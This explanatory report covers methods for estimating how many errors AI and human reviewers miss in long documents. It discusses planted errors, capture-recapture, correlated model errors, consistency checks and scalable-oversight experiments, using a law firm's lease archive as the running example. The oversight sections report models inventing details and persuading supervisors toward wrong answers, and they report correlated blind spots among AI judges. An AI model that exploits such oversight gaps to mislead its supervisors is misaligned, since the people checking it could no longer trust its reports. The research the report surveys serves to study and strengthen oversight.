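Across 2,500 papers from leading AI venues, the checker reported more mistakes in recent papers than in older ones. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 reported mistakes in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't explain the whole increase. But the increase doesn't show that papers got worse unless the checker's recall and false alarms stayed the same over those years.

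In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested whether recall depends on the type of error and how obvious it is. They made three altered copies of each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. Each copy had four errors: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a general problem such as a contradiction. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle error changed a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body, while a blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140. One astrophysics paper had too few equations to alter, so there were 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

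The table shows the percentage of the astrophysics errors that each system found, for some of the 12 systems tested. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models, runs code to check calculations and looks up cited papers.

| Reviewer and instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
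| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on the machine-learning papers, at 81.1%. Instructions made a large difference for some systems. Claude Code, a coding agent, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when told in one sentence to write a referee report. Detailed instructions led it to write scripts to check the numbers, and it found 61.0%.

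These differences can badly distort the estimate if the types of planted errors don't match those of the real ones. Suppose the firm plants equal numbers of wrong figures and wrong citations, and uses a reviewer like GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. The reviewer would find about 49% of the planted errors. If the document contains 40 real errors, all of them wrong citations, the reviewer would find about 7, and the firm would estimate a total of 15. The firm would do better to calculate recall and the number of real errors separately for each type.

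Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones. For errors in numbers in the astrophysics papers, average recall was 54% for subtle errors, 59% for clear ones and 72% for blatant ones, excluding two weak systems that found almost nothing. For general problems, recall was lowest for clear errors, at 41%, compared with 54% for subtle ones and 69% for blatant ones. The subtle ones included typos, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results. Testers' judgments of subtlety may therefore be a poor guide to how often reviewers miss an error.

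A panel of three models decided whether each review had identified each planted error. One of the researchers checked the panel's 132 decisions on one paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had counted the error as identified and the researcher disagreed, so the published recall may be slightly too high.

The researchers also ran every system on unaltered copies to count false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false, but for mathematical problems the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Higher recall sometimes came with more false alarms. A shorter version of the detailed instructions raised GPT-5.5's recall in astrophysics to 68.9%, but 17.1% of the problems the model reported were false, compared with 8.7% under the one-sentence prompt. Suppose the firm skipped step 4, and 3 of the 12 errors the lawyers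 counted as real were false alarms. The firm would then estimate 20 real errors instead of 15.

### Checking the planted errors

Some planted errors are not actually errors, and others are impossible for a reviewer to detect. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used one model to alter papers from eight fields and a second to discard changes that looked like typos or weren't wrong. They then checked 40 of the remaining changes by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors and 2 not to be errors. They couldn't decide about the other 5.

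The best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers. It combined GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. If 17.5% of the planted changes weren't really errors and it reported none of those, it would have found about 87% of the valid ones. Dividing the number of real errors it finds by 71.6% would then overestimate the total.

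Six models used with OpenAIReview found 83.3% of the errors between them, so each model missed some that others caught. The overlap between reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many errors they all missed. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found only 26.5%, probably partly because it reports just a few high-priority problems per paper and doesn't try to list every error.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, took more care to make the planted errors detectable. If a change made the abstract contradict a table, for example, Alharbi left the table unchanged as evidence of the error. Two older open models found 12.1% of 145 such errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to record evidence as it reads a paper. It found 27% of a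 set of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system.

Overall recall in these experiments ranges from about 1%, for a small model trained on conference reviews, to 81%, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Recall also depends on the errors, so the firm can't apply a published study's figure to its own lawyers or software.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't find an error without the document that reveals it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about building costs, then answered that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. A judge (a model that checks another model's output) was shown only this cautious answer and found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also shown the passages, it reported that one of them gave a price range.

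Each judge's score on a collection of labelled claims was the average of the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it left alone. Guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but the best judge without the source still scored much lower than the weakest judge with it.

The judges reached 98% of their full-source recall when given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims. The firm could save a lot of reading by giving a judge only the relevant parts of the archive, but a search for text about the Leeds lease might miss an amendment that refers to the lease only by number.

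False alarms also depended on what the judge saw. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document raised them from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In another test, numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced them from 3.36 to 2.88. Telling the judge what requirements the answer had to meet reduced them most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. So the firm should give a judge the original instructions as well as the contracts, and require it to quote the clause behind each complaint.

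### Whether recall falls with length

None of these experiments shows how recall changes from a short contract to an archive. Zubeldia and colleagues used only papers of up to 20 pages. Recall was higher on the machine-learning papers (median length 9 pages) than on the astrophysics papers (median 13), but the models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better, which could also explain the difference.

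Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's recall on false claims rose from 67% with the whole paper in one prompt to 83% with OpenAIReview, which has the model read passage by passage. Long inputs may reduce recall, but the gain could also come from OpenAIReview making the model write more. In a separate test on weak papers, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments with OpenAIReview and 7 with a single prompt. A reviewer who reports three times as many problems will usually catch more errors, whatever the input length.

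*Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of length more directly. Older GPT models found fewer inconsistencies in longer design documents, with a sharp drop beyond 5,000 characters, which is a few pages at most. The longer documents may also have been harder to check for other reasons.

Length may also make real errors harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 author-acknowledged errors from 83 papers averaging about 13,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%. Case studies in mathematics and materials science suggested that models struggled with extremely long contexts, but also with specialist knowledge that is probably rare online, so the low recall can't be attributed to length alone.

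An error's position may also affect whether a model catches it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models had the most trouble with errors in the middle of financial documents. An archive has far more text in its middle than a single contract does. If the firm planted errors mainly in the first few contracts, it might overestimate recall for the rest.

All this evidence concerns AI reviewers and documents much shorter than the archive. To measure how document length affects its lawyers, the firm could plant 50 errors in the answers about its 100 marked contracts and give the same answers to two groups of lawyers. One group would check the answers contract by contract, and the other would check them with all the contracts joined into one document. Any difference in recall larger than chance would explain would come from the length of the document or from differences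 between the groups.

### Claims about books with known answers

Testers can avoid searching for errors by writing questions whose answers they already know. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, did this for whole novels with a test called NoCha. They asked people who had already read recently published books to write pairs of claims about the same event or character, one true and one false, that differed only in the false detail. The model receives the whole book and judges each claim without seeing the other.

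A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A model that answered "true" every time would get half the claims right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

The test has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens. Most of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to have learned about them in training. To check the answers, other people who had read the same books judged 152 claims and agreed with the people who wrote them on 148, or 97.4%.

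GPT-4o had the highest NoCha score in 2024, with 55.8% of pairs right, and the five open models scored below 25%. The readers' 97.4% isn't directly comparable because it is for single claims, but it is equivalent to about 95% of pairs if mistakes on the two claims are independent. All these models are long out of date, but the results showed how little people could learn from a needle test about how well a model reads a book. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the simplest needle test at 128,000 tokens but got 40.2% of NoCha pairs right.

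In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% depended on only a sentence or two, while 48% required reasoning about the whole book. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs and 41.6% on the whole-book pairs.

The whole test cost $3,330, or about $1.66 per claim. Kim and colleagues paid almost exactly the same for each claim they had readers check in book summaries. But those checks covered only the summaries that particular models had written, while researchers can use the NoCha claims to test any later model without more human reading.

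The firm could ask people who managed the acquired company's leases to write similar pairs of claims. One claim might give 2029 as the end of the Leeds lease, and the other 2031. The managers already know about the amendment, so nobody has to read 400,000 tokens to mark the answers. However, this would measure whether the model can recognize a wrong date when shown one, not how often it writes one itself. The managers' claims may also cover only the contracts they remember best.

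### Planted errors may be easier to find

The main objection to planted errors is that reviewers may find them more easily than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested one AI reviewer on both. They used models to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy. The reviewer found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, and a smaller share of those that affected minor points. They then gave it papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, and it found the mistake in 26% by a loose standard and 16% by a strict one.

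If the firm's lawyers showed the same gap, the firm's estimate would be seriously wrong. With 12 real errors found, a recall of 70% implies a total of 17, while 26% implies 46 and 16% implies 75.

The two tests differed in more than the origin of the errors, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of origin. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the AI reviewer was designed for machine learning. The researchers also counted a planted error as found if any one of four reviews mentioned it, but for the withdrawn papers they compared reviews with the authors' explanations, some of which were vague. One explanation was a flaw in "Lemma 9". The AI review had questioned the proof of that lemma, but this didn't count as a match under the strict standard.

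Some of the planted errors may also have been easy to notice because they fitted badly into the text. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences.

Planted errors can look natural and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real ones. But the AI's errors were mostly clean, textbook mistakes, and 46% of them were in the logic of conditions. Real students made a wider variety of mistakes, and 28% of their programs didn't fit any of the study's named categories. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern that a model used to plant errors for other models to find may choose the kinds of mistakes that models notice most easily.

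Real errors have also survived earlier checks. Researchers who withdrew a paper had presumably read it many times before posting it and fixed the obvious mistakes. The firm could plant copies of the 20 real mistakes from its original test, but its lawyers have already found all of those, so those mistakes are probably easier to find than the ones the lawyers missed.

Like low recall, a difference between how often reviewers find planted errors and real ones doesn't distort the trend if it is the same at every length. But the difference can grow if the kind of real error changes with length. Suppose lawyers find 60% of planted wrong dates in both short contracts and the archive. In short contracts, the real errors are also mostly misread dates, and the lawyers find 60% of them. In the archive, most come from missed amendments, and the lawyers find only 30% of the real errors. The estimate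 would be right for short contracts but half the true number for the archive, so if the error rate doubled between the two, the estimate would show no change. The firm should therefore also plant answers that would be correct if an amendment elsewhere in the archive didn't exist.

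## Estimating errors that no reviewer found

Planted errors give misleading results if reviewers find them more easily than real ones. The firm can avoid this by having two lawyers check the same answers separately. The overlap between the real errors they find gives an estimate of how many they both missed.

Suppose the first lawyer finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second lawyer caught 10 of the first lawyer's 20, which suggests a recall of 50%. If the second lawyer's 15 errors are half of the total, the total is 30. The lawyers found 25 different errors between them, so they missed 5.

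Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gave the general formula. Let M be the unknown number of errors, p the first reader's chance of finding any one of them, and q the second reader's. The first reader should find about a = pM errors and the second about b = qM. If they work independently, both should find about c = pqM of the same errors. Then:

ab/c = (pM × qM)/(pqM) = M

Subtracting the errors that at least one reader found leaves (a − c)(b − c)/c missed errors, or 10 × 5/10 = 5 in the example.

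Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen's estimate of fish numbers in a Danish fjord in 1896 and Lincoln's estimate of waterfowl in 1930.

### Small samples

If the lawyers have no errors in common, Polya's formula divides by zero. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

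M ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

For the two lawyers this gives 29.5 errors in total, of which they missed 4.5. Webster and Kemp showed that Chapman's figure is often too low. Their method starts by treating every total and every level of recall as equally likely. For these lawyers it gives an average of about 6.6 missed errors, with a 95% range from 0 to 19. With so few errors, the firm could conclude little more than that the lawyers probably missed some.

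The estimate ab/c improves as the number of errors grows. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2026) proved a lower bound on the chance that it falls within a given distance of the true number. The bound is very conservative. For readers with recalls of 67% and 50%, it guarantees a 95% chance that the estimate is within 20% of the true number only if there are at least 21,600 errors, while a standard approximation suggests that about 50 are enough.

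Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a document, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. It has tended to underestimate the total. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, blamed assumptions that real inspections don't fully meet.

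### Shared blind spots and different specialities

Now suppose the archive contains another 30 errors that neither lawyer can see, perhaps because both overlook the same kind of amendment. The lawyers still find 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. The true total is now 60, so they missed 35 errors instead of 5, but they can't tell this from the three counts.

Errors that are hard, but not impossible, to find can distort these estimates. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that a model of proofreading can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to spot than others. Two readers who both miss the hard misprints will mostly find the same easy ones, and the large overlap makes their recall look higher than it is.

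The estimate will instead be too high if the readers have different specialities, because they will find few of the same errors. For example, one lawyer may be good at spotting wrong dates and the other at spotting wrong payments. In the table, the archive has 30 wrong dates and 30 wrong payments, and each lawyer finds 30 errors on average.

| Share of errors each lawyer finds | Expected number found by both | Estimated total (true total 60) |
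|---|---|---|
| Both find 50% of each kind | 15 | 60 |
| Both find 80% of dates and 20% of payments | 20.4 | 44 |
| One finds 80% of dates and 20% of payments, the other the reverse | 9.6 | 94 |

The firm could correct for this by making separate estimates for dates and payments, but only if it knows which differences matter.

Poor matching also distorts the estimate. One lawyer might describe a mistake as "wrong end date for Leeds" and the other might describe the same mistake as "amendment ignored". If the firm fails to match three of the ten shared errors, c falls to 7 and the estimate rises from 30 to 43. If it wrongly treats two different errors as one, c rises and the estimate falls.

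Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, showed how to estimate the number of defects without matching the errors that two inspectors found. Their method needs only the number of errors that each inspector finds in each of many items. It estimates the inspectors' recall from how strongly their counts are related across items. This takes a lot of data. In simulations with 10 defects per item, 100 items and recalls of 40% and 70%, the simpler version of the estimate had a standard deviation of 2.5 defects. The method also assumes that every item has the same expected number of defects. If some contracts are more error-prone than others, both lawyers will find more errors in those, and the method will overestimate their recall.

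Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on runs where the true total was known. The task was to estimate the number of actions AI agents had taken from incomplete logs, with each log equivalent to a reviewer. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of what the agents had changed, the 95% range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, excluding another 23 runs with technical faults. When Theodoro compared only two logs that had lost records in the same outages, the range contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. Those estimates were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of roughly 330 actions.

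In other tests with simulated losses, inexact matching reduced the share of ranges that contained the true value from 95% to 40% in one setting. Nothing in the estimates showed that they were wrong, so the firm would have to look at how its reviewers work to judge whether they are likely to miss the same errors.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The firm might save money by using two AI models as its reviewers, preferably from different companies, but even those often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. Some wrong options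 may simply be more tempting than others, but the firm's two reviewers would still tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

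effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. The firm could add any number of such judges without the result exceeding 2.6. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many items were chosen because people disagreed about them, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

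Other 2026 studies have similar results and similar complications. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models answered 84 questions that one model had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. This may be because the instructions clearly supported an answer that differed from the human label.

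*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies measured whether models overlook the same errors in a long document. Different models catch some different errors, as the six tested by Nguyen and colleagues did. But the evidence weighs against assuming that models miss errors independently, and an estimate of the number of missed errors based on two AI reviewers is more likely to be too low than too high. A lawyer and a model would probably make a better pair, because they have less reason to miss the same errors.

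### A comparison with a complete record

Researchers rarely know the true number of errors in a real document, so they usually can't check a capture-recapture estimate against it. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) used documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had a complete record of tens of thousands of items, but these were citations, not errors.

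Takamatsu and colleagues studied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof fills about 175,000 files, which cite one another's theorems and definitions. The compiled version records all these citations, and a sample of 1,000 files contained 74,660 of them. Takamatsu and colleagues also searched the text of the same files for citations, then applied the capture-recapture formula to the compiled record and the search results as if these were two reviewers' lists.

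A simple search gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, and a more careful one gave 1.14 times. Since the first list was complete, a equals the true total, so the estimate divided by the truth is b/c, the number of citations the search reported divided by the number it got right. The simple search reported 14,704 and got 12,025 right, which gives 1.22. It also missed 84% of the real citations, which did not affect the ratio.

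The study doesn't test how well the method works with two incomplete lists, and it can't show the effect of shared blind spots, because a complete record has none. But it does show how much false alarms can inflate an estimate. For the simple search, the usual formula gave a very narrow 95% range of 90,654 to 91,930 citations, far above the true count of 74,660. The firm should discard false alarms before it compares its lawyers' lists.

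Some citations also never appear by name in the text, because Lean fills them in when it compiles the file. Two text searches would both miss all of these citations, and the overlap between the searches would not show that they exist.

### Consistency checks

Some errors are detectable without a second reviewer because the model's answers contradict each other. If a model's answers give a lease a start date of 5 March 2021, a term of eight years and an end date of 4 March 2031, at least one of the three is wrong. A program can detect this contradiction without reading the lease, but a person still has to find out which answer to correct.

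In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking models for consistency on tasks where people can't reliably judge the answers. They found a chess program that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, which is impossible. A model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

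The firm could ask the model about all 2,000 clauses twice, wording the questions differently the second time. Suppose 20 pairs of answers disagree. If the errors in the two runs are independent, each run contains about 10. But the model could also make the same error in both runs. For example, a model that always misses the amendment to the Leeds lease will give 2031 as the end date however the firm words the question. If the model misreads 30 other clauses the same way both times, there are still 20 disagreements, but each run contains about 40 errors.

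There are therefore at least as many errors as failed checks, provided the firm doesn't count the same wrong answer twice. Passing every check is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude models wrote the instructions for a system of AI agents and then audited them repeatedly, until the ninth audit found no errors. According to the paper, this shows only that the instructions are internally consistent, because the models that wrote them and the models that audited them may miss the same errors.

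### Judging a text whole and in pieces

Consistency checks can also measure the effect of length. The firm could have the model review the archive as one input, then review each contract separately, and compare the two sets of 2,000 answers. Suppose they differ on 60 clauses. The lawyers check those 60 and find that the whole-archive answer is wrong on 45 and the separate answer is wrong on the other 15. The whole-archive review has 30 more errors, so its error rate is 1.5 percentage points higher.

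Errors that both reviews share don't affect this difference, because they add equally to both totals. The firm can measure how much the error rate changes without knowing the rate itself, and its lawyers need to check only 60 clauses, though they must judge those correctly. The comparison combines the effects of L and N, since the model answers 2,000 questions at once in one review and 20 at a time in the other.

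AI reviewers can be tested in the same way. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models to mark the errors in translations. The models saw the same translations in short segments, as whole documents, and in groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens with the original text included. The errors were the same each time, so a reliable reviewer would have marked the same number. All three models marked fewer as the texts got longer. GPT-4o and the smaller Claude model also ranked translation systems less like human experts did.

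Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models have learned to give short answers. Claude's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it reviewed a whole document, but totaled about 1,000 when it reviewed the same document in segments. In a large collection of ordinary chats, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens. If they are right, a reviewer could read an entire archive properly and still report only a fraction of the errors.

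They tried several remedies:

- Giving the model five worked examples of about the same length as the text hardly increased the number of errors it marked in long texts, and its rankings still got worse.
- Asking for an overall quality score as well as a list of errors didn't solve the problem by itself.
- Showing the model the full document but asking it to judge one sentence at a time kept the number of errors much steadier, especially for GPT-4o. In long texts, the marked passages also matched those marked by human experts better.
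- Training GPT-4o on 43,307 marked examples of all three lengths made its error counts more consistent and kept its rankings accurate.

The trained model marked fewer errors in short texts than the other methods, yet ranked the translation systems well. Some of the extra errors that judges mark in short texts may therefore be false alarms or trivial, so a drop in the count doesn't always mean that recall fell. The models date from 2024 and the longest texts were only a few pages, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for current models and an archive.

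Judging one sentence at a time is expensive for long inputs. At $3.20 per prompt, sending the whole archive with each of 2,000 clauses would cost $6,400, before any discount for repeated text. Judging this way also can't catch a sentence that the translator left out, because it only checks sentences that are in the translation. Domhan and Zhu didn't test errors that depend on several parts of a document, such as inconsistent terms.

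Splitting the text completely takes less work but hides any error whose evidence is spread across two pieces, for example when two contracts disagree about who pays for repairs. If the firm splits the archive into 100 contracts of 20 clauses, the reviewer sees 19,000 of the 1,999,000 pairs of clauses together (about 1%). The model can also do worse on the pieces than on the whole archive, because a piece may lack amendments that appear in other contracts.

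The firm could instead give the reviewer every pair of contracts. That takes 4,950 prompts of about 8,000 tokens each and would cost roughly $320 plus the cost of the output. Every pair of clauses would then appear together in a short input, but the reviewer could still miss a contradiction that involves three contracts.

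## From tasks that can be checked to tasks that cannot

Planted errors work for questions with definite answers, such as when a lease ends. But experienced lawyers disagree on some questions, such as whether a court would enforce an unusual penalty clause. For those, the firm couldn't plant clear errors or agree on which reported errors were real. It would have to test the model on questions it can mark and assume that the results also hold for the ones it can't.

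### Supervisors who know less than the model

Researchers can study this assumption with questions that the people supervising a model can't check but somebody else can. In sandwiching, a design that Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then score the result. If the non-experts do almost as well as experts would have, their way of supervising the model might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

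Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In one experiment, participants lacked reading time rather than expertise. They had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could scroll through the story and question a chatbot that had the full text. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with known answers, so nobody had to mark the responses afterwards. Guessing would score 25%.

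| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants alone, in five minutes | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the model | 86.0% |
| People with no time limit (published estimate) | 93.5% |

The participants and the model did better together than either did alone, but even their combined vote was wrong about twice as often as people who had time to read. It was wrong on about 11 of the 89 questions where its combined confidence was at the top of the scale, so a firm that rechecked only the answers its lawyers doubted would have missed those errors.

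The experiment was small, with 100 questions and four participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant, who scored 89% without the model, because sandwiching requires supervisors who need the model's help.

Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. They found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details. The paper's example of a participant accepting a false claim comes from a second experiment, on exam questions with no text to search. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 study. The participant started new conversations to see whether the model would contradict itself. The model twice rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, or favoured another, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

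### What a five-minute limit leaves out

A participant reading 250 words a minute could read a quarter of the story in five minutes. A lawyer with less than five hours for the archive would be in a similar position. Both have to rely on the model to find the important passages, but they can check a passage once they have it. With the short story, however, researchers can also find out who was right.

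But the time limit only makes the document too long for the person. The experiment leaves out several difficulties of a real archive:

- The story is only about 7,000 tokens long, so the model's own accuracy may be much higher than it would be on 400,000.
- A search for "Leeds" might find three passages in a story and 300 in an archive. The participant can read all three, but the lawyer may stop before reaching the amendment.
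- A multiple-choice question gives the participant four answers to compare. In an open-ended review, the lawyer may not realize that another answer exists.
- Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. The firm would get no such feedback on questions it can't mark.
- Each participant had one question to answer at a time, while the lawyers have 2,000 answers to check and may tire.

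*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) raises the same general objection, that success on tasks made difficult by withholding information may not carry over to more complex real tasks. The five-minute experiment is better evidence of how people use a model to search a text than of how many errors they would miss in an archive.

### Later experiments with less encouraging results

A supervisor may do well with a model by answering the easy questions alone and accepting the model's answers to the rest. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2022 experiments and found signs of this on the exam questions. Participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because they asked more when they didn't know the answer. The stories showed no such pattern, so this strategy doesn't explain the gains from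 help with reading.

They then ran two experiments using questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. The participants scored 55% before the conversations and 71% afterwards, which was worse than if they had always accepted the model's initial answer. Seeing arguments for both choices first made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

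In the second experiment, 106 people had about 20 minutes per question to check GPT-4's answers online. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Participants' accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4's answers were again 75% correct. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than everyone in the main experiment.

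After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. They may have counted every true detail they found as support for the model's conclusion. A lawyer who confirms the tenant, the rent and the start date of the Leeds lease could likewise become more confident in a wrong end date. The firm could reduce this risk by having lawyers answer a sample of questions before they see the model's answers.

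In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Recchia and colleagues report in *FindTheFlaws* that several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate led to more accurate decisions than advice from a single model. However, the single model in those comparisons had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. An ordinary chatbot gives its preferred answer, which is usually right, so it is harder to improve on. As of July 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no published test in which human judges using such a method beat people who had heard only a leading model's preferred answer.

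*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to open-ended work. Users with little software expertise direct a model as it writes a product requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document. These methods remain experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI lab using them in production.

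### Training on easy examples

The firm might instead train a model on clauses that its lawyers can mark with confidence, then use it on the ones they can't. It would be relying on easy-to-hard generalization, in which training on easy examples improves performance on hard ones. Whether this happens depends partly on what researchers count as hard.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two influential studies from 2024. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and question length, and found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues, who used human ratings of difficulty, found that a model trained to solve easy problems might not solve harder ones, but that a model trained to evaluate solutions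 to easy problems could still evaluate solutions to harder ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that this approach assumes that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a mathematical proof is often easier than writing it, but checking that a list includes every contradiction in an archive may not be easier than compiling the list.

Kordi and colleagues defined difficulty by what models get wrong. They collected the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula used in educational testing:

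chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability, β is a question's difficulty and e is about 2.718. When θ equals β, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If the question is one unit easier, the chance rises to 73%. They sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when it was large enough, the trained model could do worse than the original. Most human measures of difficulty had little relation to which questions models got wrong. In one set of maths problems, models did worse on problems with more steps (a correlation of 0.49 between steps and difficulty), but in another there was almost no relation (−0.08). Lawyers' judgement of which clauses are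 easy may therefore be a poor guide to which ones the model gets right.

The failure may be due as much to the training method as to difficulty. Dividing 1,319 questions into ten levels leaves about 132 for training, and the researchers used only plain fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler tasks, measuring difficulty with a complexity score based on features such as the number of planning steps. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved results on harder tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing good answers, worked best.

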